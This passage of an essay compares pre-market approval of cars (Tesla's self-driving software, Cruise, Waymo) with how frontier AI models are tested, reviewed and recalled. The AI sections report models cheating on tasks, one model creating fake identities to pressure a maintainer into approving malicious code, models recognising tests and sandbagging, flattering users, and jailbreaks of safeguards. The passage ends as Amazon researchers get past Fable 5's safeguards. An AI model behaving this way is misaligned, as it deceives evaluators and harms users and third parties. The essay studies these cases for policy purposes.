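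The study therefore gives some reason to prefer particular standards, but almost no reason to prefer one way of checking that cars meet them. It also covers crash protection, which regulators had been refining for decades. New technology is a harder test of a regime, and one company has taken much the same cars and driving software through both regimes.

### Tesla's release in America

Tesla introduced Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, in October 2015. Five years later, Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights. Despite the name, the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla needed no permission for either release. No federal standard covered software that steers a car under a driver's supervision, so Tesla had no standard to certify the software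 against, and NHTSA had to rely on its authority over defects.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were present. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

Two recalls came in 2023:

- In February Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD. NHTSA had found that the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, roll through stop signs, or respond too slowly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent an update.
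- In December it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. The update added more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver's attention.

Both repairs went out over the air, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December repair had worked. Repaired cars had kept crashing, and Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. Regulators had objected that inattentive drivers could misuse Autopilot, and those drivers could still leave that part of the repair off.

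### What nine crashes revealed

The investigation of FSD in poor visibility best shows how regulators learn under the American system. FSD relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA suspected that it failed to detect when sun glare, fog or dust had obscured their view. The agency began its investigation in October 2024 with four crashes. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

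Reports of two of the nine crashes came from Tesla, and the other seven came from the media or from a 2021 standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and automated systems. None came from drivers' complaints or from the early-warning reports that failed to expose the ignition switch defect. The standing order has clearly improved the supply of information, but it still depends on companies to report crashes. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects a degraded view. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

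In the crashes NHTSA examined, FSD gave a warning only immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla said that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

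In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far its cars had driven each month with FSD on, which cars had received an improvement in how the cameras handle glare, and which conditions the software could not recognise. It also asked for everything behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant because Tesla began dropping radar in 2021. These are sensible questions for an examiner to ask before release, but NHTSA was asking them more than 20 months into its investigation, and it could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

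Nine crashes among millions of cars do not prove that FSD is more dangerous than an unassisted driver. But a regulator that must ask the manufacturer how often people use the system will also struggle to show that it is safer.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas over running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. It was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries (新浪汽车, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In October 2026, Lambert reported on a crash that killed a school board member (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). A month later, Hill and Parkinson found further deaths in federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). The public versions of these records are heavily redacted, so outsiders often cannot tell which system was on or what it did.

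Tesla has since self-certified the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, telling NHTSA that it met every applicable safety standard. Commercial service began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit dated the same day to examine how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Under type approval, an authority would have settled that question before the car carried any passengers.

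### Tesla's application in Europe

By 2024, Europe had a rule for this kind of software. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate continuously while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to monitor and warn the driver, and the manufacturer to report on safety in use. But Tesla wanted to offer more than the regulation allowed. FSD lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and starts manoeuvres itself, in cities and on country roads as well as motorways. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) describes this combination as going beyond even the next round of changes to the regulation. Tesla therefore needed the exemption for new technology, and it applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

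Tesla and RDW ran a joint testing programme for about 18 months. According to heise's *Tesla FSD in the EU*, Tesla announced in late 2025 that it expected approval in February 2026 and invited people to thank RDW, but RDW would not confirm that it could grant approval at all. RDW granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, five and a half years after the first American customers received FSD. The examination took up less than a third of that time. For most of the rest, no regulation covered such systems and Tesla had no application under test.

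RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists the evidence for the approval. RDW's staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in heavy traffic and extreme weather. Tesla supplied data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD, which RDW compared with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its data experts independently reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the system also had to meet more than 400 requirements.

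The approved version tracks the driver's eyes and checks that their hands are free to take the wheel. It warns inattentive drivers and eventually locks them out for a time. RDW also increased the required safety reporting from yearly to monthly. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so American crashes cannot simply be counted against the European system, nor Tesla's American mileage in its favour.

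This is far more evidence than NHTSA had before FSD reached American drivers, but it doesn't show that the system makes driving safer. Tests on 1.8 million kilometres can reveal frequent errors, but deaths are much too rare to assess over that distance. By June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven another 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", in RDW's words. On American roads somebody dies about once every 130 million kilometres, so even a system no safer than ordinary driving could easily produce that result.

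RDW's claim also became weaker. In April it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote only "at least as safe". Both claims compare FSD with other assistance systems rather than with a car that has none. ETSC points out that independent research has found no benefit from assistance systems beyond the crash-avoidance equipment European law already requires. Jennifer Homendy, who heads the NTSB, the American crash investigation agency, said in March 2026 that such systems work mainly as conveniences. The NTSB had just finished investigating two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free motorway system that several European countries had approved.

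### What other governments changed

The Dutch approval let drivers set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, or 75 kilometres an hour on a street limited to 50. RDW's examiners must have seen this setting, since it was in the menu. France, Germany, Sweden and safety groups objected. Germany said it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla cut the margin to 10 percent and changed the product's name.

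In November 2026 RDW approved both changes. FSD became Tesla Assisted Driving, and the margin now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). Later that month, RDW approved a requirement for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour, according to San Vicente (*Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, 2026). RDW did not have to amend its April approval to cover the lower speeds, because the original conditions still applied.

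So the most visible improvements came from governments that had not examined the car. They had leverage because Tesla needed their votes. Approval for the whole Union requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of its people. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, once among the most vocal critics, will vote in favour on 15 December and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission still wanted further safety changes before the vote.

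American regulators had no comparable power. They could ask Tesla to change a setting, but they had to show a defect to compel the change. The February 2023 recall concerned speed limits, among other things, but it came more than two years after the release.

The worst weakness of the European process is its secrecy. The committee of member states meets in private, and outsiders have no formal way to submit evidence. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed, and RDW says that it cannot always release commercially sensitive material. In June 2026, critics claimed that Tesla had misled regulators about its safety data. RDW denied this, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026), and may well be right, but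 outsiders cannot check.

Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes and publish what it finds. In July 2026 a Swiss official asked who would analyse safety data from countries that had adopted the Dutch approval. According to ETSC, RDW answered that it would contact the authorities in any country where a problem arose. Some countries have done more of their own work. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions before deciding whether to accept the Dutch approval.

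### Driverless taxis and the power to take away a permit

Tesla's supervised systems rely on a driver to catch the software's mistakes, but driverless taxis have no such backup. California has long required companies to hold state permits before running driverless taxis, so part of the United States has a form of pre-market approval for driving software alongside federal self-certification.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. When Cruise staff met regulators, they played a video of the incident but did not describe what it showed. A law firm hired by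 Cruise later found that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, partly because, it said, Cruise had withheld information. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA settled with the company for $1.5 million, but only in September 2024. Two months later Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors then stopped funding the taxi business.

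Federal penalties of that size mean little to a company spending billions. Cruise's California permit mattered far more. Volkswagen, similarly, confessed only when regulators refused to certify its next model year. But requiring a permit didn't prevent the crash, even though California had examined Cruise before letting it operate.

Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a better record but has still had to recall its software several times. In December 2023 two of its taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because the truck was being towed at an odd angle and the software predicted its path wrongly. Waymo updated its whole fleet by mid-January and filed the recall, for 444 vehicles, in February. Later recalls dealt with taxis that had struck a utility pole, gates and chains. In each case Waymo could fix every vehicle within weeks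 because it owns the fleet and doesn't need customers to agree to an update.

School buses have proved harder. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and a stop sign, since children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo taxis driving past buses showing these signals. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a video showed a similar incident in Atlanta. Waymo updated the software by mid-November and recalled just over 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported violations after the update. The district had also asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and the company declined. In January 2026 the NTSB began its own investigation.

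That recall had a completion rate of effectively 100 percent, but the taxis still passed school buses. An examiner with a list of traffic laws could have tested for this before launch, using a bus, a stop sign and a dummy. The towed truck is a better argument for learning from use, since few people would have thought to test for it.

Waiting for the taxis to behave perfectly would also have done harm. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company was evaluating its own product, but it reports its crashes under the federal order, so outsiders can check at least part of the comparison. If the figure is roughly right, keeping these taxis off the road until they handled school buses perfectly would have caused more injuries than it prevented. Requiring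 them to stay away from school buses in the meantime would have had very little downside.

### The approval system NHTSA considered in 2016

American officials anticipated much of this. In September 2016 NHTSA published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which asked manufacturers to voluntarily submit a letter covering 15 subjects, from crash protection to the ethics of the software's choices. The policy also set out powers that Congress might give the agency, including pre-market approval.

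NHTSA described two versions of pre-market approval, both modeled on aviation. The first would replace self-certification altogether, so that no automated vehicle could be sold until the agency had tested it and agreed that it was safe. Under the second, a hybrid, manufacturers would keep certifying ordinary equipment against existing standards, and the agency would approve only the automated features that no standard covered. Both would have needed a new law and many more staff. Certifying the Boeing 787 airliner had taken the aviation authority about eight years and 200,000 hours of staff time, and car models change much faster than airliners. NHTSA also considered asking for authority over software changes made after sale.

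The hybrid addressed the same gap that let Tesla release FSD to the public four years later. It would not have required anyone to re-examine parts such as windscreen wipers, and a small team could have asked Tesla in 2020 about glare, driver attention and the mileage it was recording. It is less certain that the team could have judged the answers, because the defects office was short of expertise at the time.

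Congress did not grant the power. A new administration replaced the policy in 2017 with shorter voluntary guidance that dropped the approval options. Since then the federal government has mainly required information. The 2021 crash-reporting order was the largest step, and NHTSA loosened some of its deadlines and thresholds in 2025. In January 2025 the agency also proposed a voluntary programme, which companies worried about the result could stay out of. Participants would undergo an independent assessment of how they manage safety and share data in return for a more public form of federal oversight.

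The United Nations and the European Union instead allowed automated driving in stages. In 2020 the UN's World Forum adopted its first regulation for a system that drives without constant supervision. It limited the system to slow motorway traffic, then later raised the permitted speed to 130 kilometres an hour. In 2022 the European Union added rules for approving fully driverless vehicles, with a cap of 1,500 a year for each type. The UN later added Regulation 171 for supervised systems. Britain and Japan have since asked the UN to pause the expansion of Regulation 171 until there is more experience with the systems it already allows, according to ETSC.

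In January 2026, a United Nations working party agreed a draft global regulation for automated driving. It would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, show that it manages safety competently, and monitor its vehicles in use. The drafters prepared one text for countries that approve vehicles and a parallel one that the United States could adopt under self-certification. A manufacturer could write much the same safety case for both markets, but only the countries that approve vehicles would require it to convince someone else before selling the car.

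## What can tests before release show about a frontier model?

If a developer has to convince an examiner before release, the simplest evidence is a long series of trials in which nothing goes wrong. But even a very long series proves little about a product that people use on a huge scale.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that an examiner cannot yet rule out with 95 percent confidence:

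*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,500 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 500 at that confidence level.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one person died, the distance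 would rise to about 435 million miles. Some of the comparisons they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

The same rule applies to Tesla's Dutch record. If nobody died in the 24 million kilometres driven after approval, the true rate could still be as high as one death per 8 million kilometres, about eighteen times the rate given above for American drivers.

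For an AI model the numbers are larger still. Suppose that people use a model a billion times a day, and that a failure means giving somebody seriously dangerous help:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

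Testers can improve on this by concentrating on dangerous requests, since most users never make one. If a million of the billion daily requests are attempts at misuse, 100,000 trials on realistic attempts without a failure lower the figure in the last column from 30,000 to 30. This is one reason evaluators spend their time attacking a model rather than having ordinary conversations with it.

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI models. A hundred thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions may provide little more evidence than a hundred trials, which would leave a failure rate of 3 percent possible. People who want to misuse a model also choose their own wording, keep trying, and share whatever works, so a trick that gets past a model's safeguards once may work for everyone who hears about it.

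### Finding a danger and ruling one out

A tester needs only one clear success to show that a model has a dangerous ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built that simulation and later built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title compromised it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and had no human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

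The test gave examiners clear evidence that these models could break into a fairly secure network without help. It does not show that an ordinary customer could get either model to do the same, because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than planned.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve the network in any attempt. By the same reasoning as before, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent, and a real attacker can keep trying. Better tools might also raise the rate. An examiner can therefore be much more confident in certifying that a dangerous ability is present than in certifying that it is absent.

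Outside testers have learned a good deal about frontier models before release. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates such models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks (*Progress Report*, 2025). Cheating can make a score misleadingly high, since a model that exploits a loophole gets credit for work it did not do.

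AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, and it helps developers fix them. Anthropic later disclosed that during one of these tests, its Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. The test exposed behaviour that any examiner would want to know about, but it also reached a person outside the laboratory, a problem crash tests don't have.

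### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

An evaluation measures what a model can do with the tools, instructions and time that the testers give it. The results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and work through many steps. techUK, a British trade association, notes in its summary of AISI's findings that better scaffolding consistently improved models' results on cyber evaluations.

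A low score is hard to trust because other people may build better scaffolding than the testers did, including after release. A company that connects an approved model to new tools may give it abilities that no examiner saw, without changing the model itself. Developers also change the model's standing instructions, safeguards and weights (its trained parameters), and each change makes the product less like the one the examiners tested. Car regulators have the same problem with software updates, but users can also add to an AI model's abilities by writing better instructions, which drivers cannot do with a car.

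Testers can leave a margin for this by using the best tools they have, switching the safeguards off and allowing many attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to that in its cyber tests. But the size of the margin has to be a guess, and recent guesses have quickly become outdated. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that frontier models still struggled with realistic cyber challenges that required success at several stages. Mythos Preview completed one about four months later. By the following December, models had also beaten AISI's hardest network, and the institute acknowledged that the speed of progress had surprised it. The report's finding may well have been correct when it was published, since the change came from newer models. But a regulator's testing rule based on that finding would have been out of date by spring 2026.

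### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory. But an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often contain signs that they are artificial, such as an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave or a company that doesn't exist. A model that notices these signs may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also deliberately perform worse, which evaluators call sandbagging.

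The upper limit calculated earlier from *n* clean trials applies only to the failure rate in situations that the model classifies as tests. Running a million more of the same trials would not show how often it fails in other situations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their covert capabilities, such as acting harmfully without detection, may be stronger than it believes.

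Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning a broad tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. It relies on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. Anthropic rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each of these alone, so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

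Combining checks works if their errors are independent. In a hypothetical case, four independent checks that each miss a problem 30 percent of the time would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if a single cause can fool all four, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of testing, they could all miss it as much as 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's evidence probably falls in between, because the results of its behavioural assessment clearly depend on whether the model detects the test, but the way the model was trained does not.

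Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is strategically underperforming on tests. METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that this was unlikely. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. But METR was relying on the developer for those answers, much as the EPA had to rely on Volkswagen's description of its own software. A dishonest or mistaken answer would have weakened METR's conclusion without METR knowing.

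### Safeguards that hold at launch

Since many frontier models have dangerous abilities, the case for releasing them often rests on their safeguards. AISI tests those safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart.

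This is real progress, and it gives an examiner something to measure. A regulator could require that a jailbreak take at least a certain number of expert hours, which is more realistic than requiring that none exist. But several hours is a modest barrier for a model with millions of users, because many of them will be willing to spend an afternoon jailbreaking it and can publish what they find. The 40-fold difference also means that an examiner could learn little about one developer's safeguards from a test of another's.

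A safeguard can also fail without anyone attacking it. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. The new rating was still no higher than "low".

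A test at launch cannot catch a gap that opens later, or one in a part of the system that the testers did not examine. A model's safeguards need something like Europe's checks on conformity of production, but probably far more often than every three years, because a developer can change or misconfigure the safeguards in minutes.

### When the tests become too easy

A test stops being informative once every model passes it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR found Mythos Preview "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or longer. One more success raises the pass rate on those five tasks by 20 percentage points, so METR stopped giving precise estimates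 above 16 hours.

Anthropic has run into the same difficulty. Models now do so well on its best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research that the tests no longer separate a very capable model from a dangerous one. The company still rated this risk as low in August, but with less confidence than before.

Developers can write harder tests, but a task that would take an expert several weeks is expensive to design and check. Elaborate tests are also easier to get wrong, as AISI's setup error shows. When no available test is hard enough, developers rely on softer evidence, such as asking employees how much a model helps them. A regulator relying on a fixed examination would have the same problem without access to a company's private data, and could mistake a perfect score on an outdated safety test for evidence that the model is safe.

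### The developer's judgment and an outsider's

The best comparison between developers' own assessments and outside ones comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had made, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

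METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Experience after release made up for a weak case before it, which supports learning from use. But this only worked because the model turned out to be safe in this respect. If it had been dangerous, people would have found out through the harm it caused.

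Outside review can improve a developer's case as well as assess it. METR also reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic produced the first version on 11 February and sent a revised one on 3 March. METR (2026) expected the company to make similar changes to the public report.

Reviewers' access varies a great deal, and the developer decides how much they get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected the terms to be different for later work.

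A pilot study earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had a wider scope. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

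All these arrangements are voluntary. Unlike a European approval authority, METR cannot keep a product off the market until it has enough evidence. It can only decline to do the review or publish a complaint, and a developer that expects a bad result does not have to invite METR.

### How much had AI sped up Anthropic's research?

The most detailed outside assessment so far concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Under its safety policy, the company must treat AI-driven progress as a serious warning sign once its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speed-up must plausibly come from AI and not from more computing power or other inputs, and that the threshold applies whether the company observes that pace or only expects it. A company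 that uses its current models to help train better ones could move from a tolerable risk to a serious one faster than outsiders can test for it.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic sounded less certain in a private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two "seems plausible".

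METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the warning threshold. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

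The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, estimated in its main benchmark analysis that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was. Most of the team concluded that the true figure was probably around two, but said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

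With uncertainty that wide, someone has to decide which side of the threshold to report, and here Anthropic made that decision itself. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a central estimate but misleading as a public statement, because readers could not see how close the estimate was to the threshold or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed it. An outside examiner with the same data would have faced the same uncertainty but had less reason to resolve it in the company's favour. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that the company had already crossed it.

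METR had unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times and saw benchmark results for unreleased models. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, about a third of the time the Dutch authority's staff spent on test runs of Tesla's software. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

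METR could publish its overall conclusions, the benchmark estimates and some of what employees told it. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that such a figure is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

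METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, explaining that these could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that this material was redacted and which conclusions depended on it. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since the figures that would let the public check METR's work could also help a competitor. But without them, readers have to take METR's word for its central judgment that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI, a figure METR calls substantially uncertain.

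METR is also less independent than a regulator. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, and METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. European technical services have a similar problem because they depend on fees from manufacturers, but an authority supervises them and can see the evidence they saw. A government examiner bound to secrecy could read the evidence that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors and still report whether the company had crossed its threshold.

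Such an examiner would also have to start before a model's public release. One of the most useful dates in METR's analysis was the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because a model can already be helping to build its successor by then. Some of the models METR considered never went on sale, so an approval required only before sale would not have covered them.

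## Can a frontier model be recalled?

Whether a frontier model can be recalled depends on who holds copies of it. Most people use frontier models through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can shut off their access within hours. The developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that users have downloaded, or copies of any model that have been stolen. A model used only by the developer's staff may do harm before outsiders know it exists.

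### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI carried out what was in effect a voluntary recall when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the update's release and withdrawal. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a temporary fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users didn't have to do anything. American car recalls, which rely on owners to respond to a letter and visit a dealer, reach about three-quarters of the vehicles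 after more than a year.

Users did much of the detecting. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach more people than any car recall.

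Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user trial. One likely cause of the fault was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial could easily miss this fault because it also measured users' approval.

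An outside examiner would have caught the fault only with a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI added afterwards. Ordinary use exposed it in about two days. Learning after release worked well here, although it helped that the fault was common and easy to see.

### What Anthropic tested before releasing Fable 5

Anthropic was forced to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

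Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic disclosed at launch that the British institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company also warned that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible.

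Fable's classifiers passed suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government did not object. But no American official had the job of approving the model, so the lack of an objection did not amount to approval.

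### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.
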